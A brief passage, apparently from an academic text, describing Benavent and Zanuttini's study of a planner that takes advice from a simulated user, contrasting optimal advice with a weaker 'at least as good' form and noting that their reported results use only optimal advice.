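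Benavent and Zanuttini's simulated user always knew the optimal action, but a real person facing a complicated problem often won't. For such cases, they define a weaker form of advice, in which the user says only that some action is at least as good as the planner's current choice. All their reported results use optimal advice.
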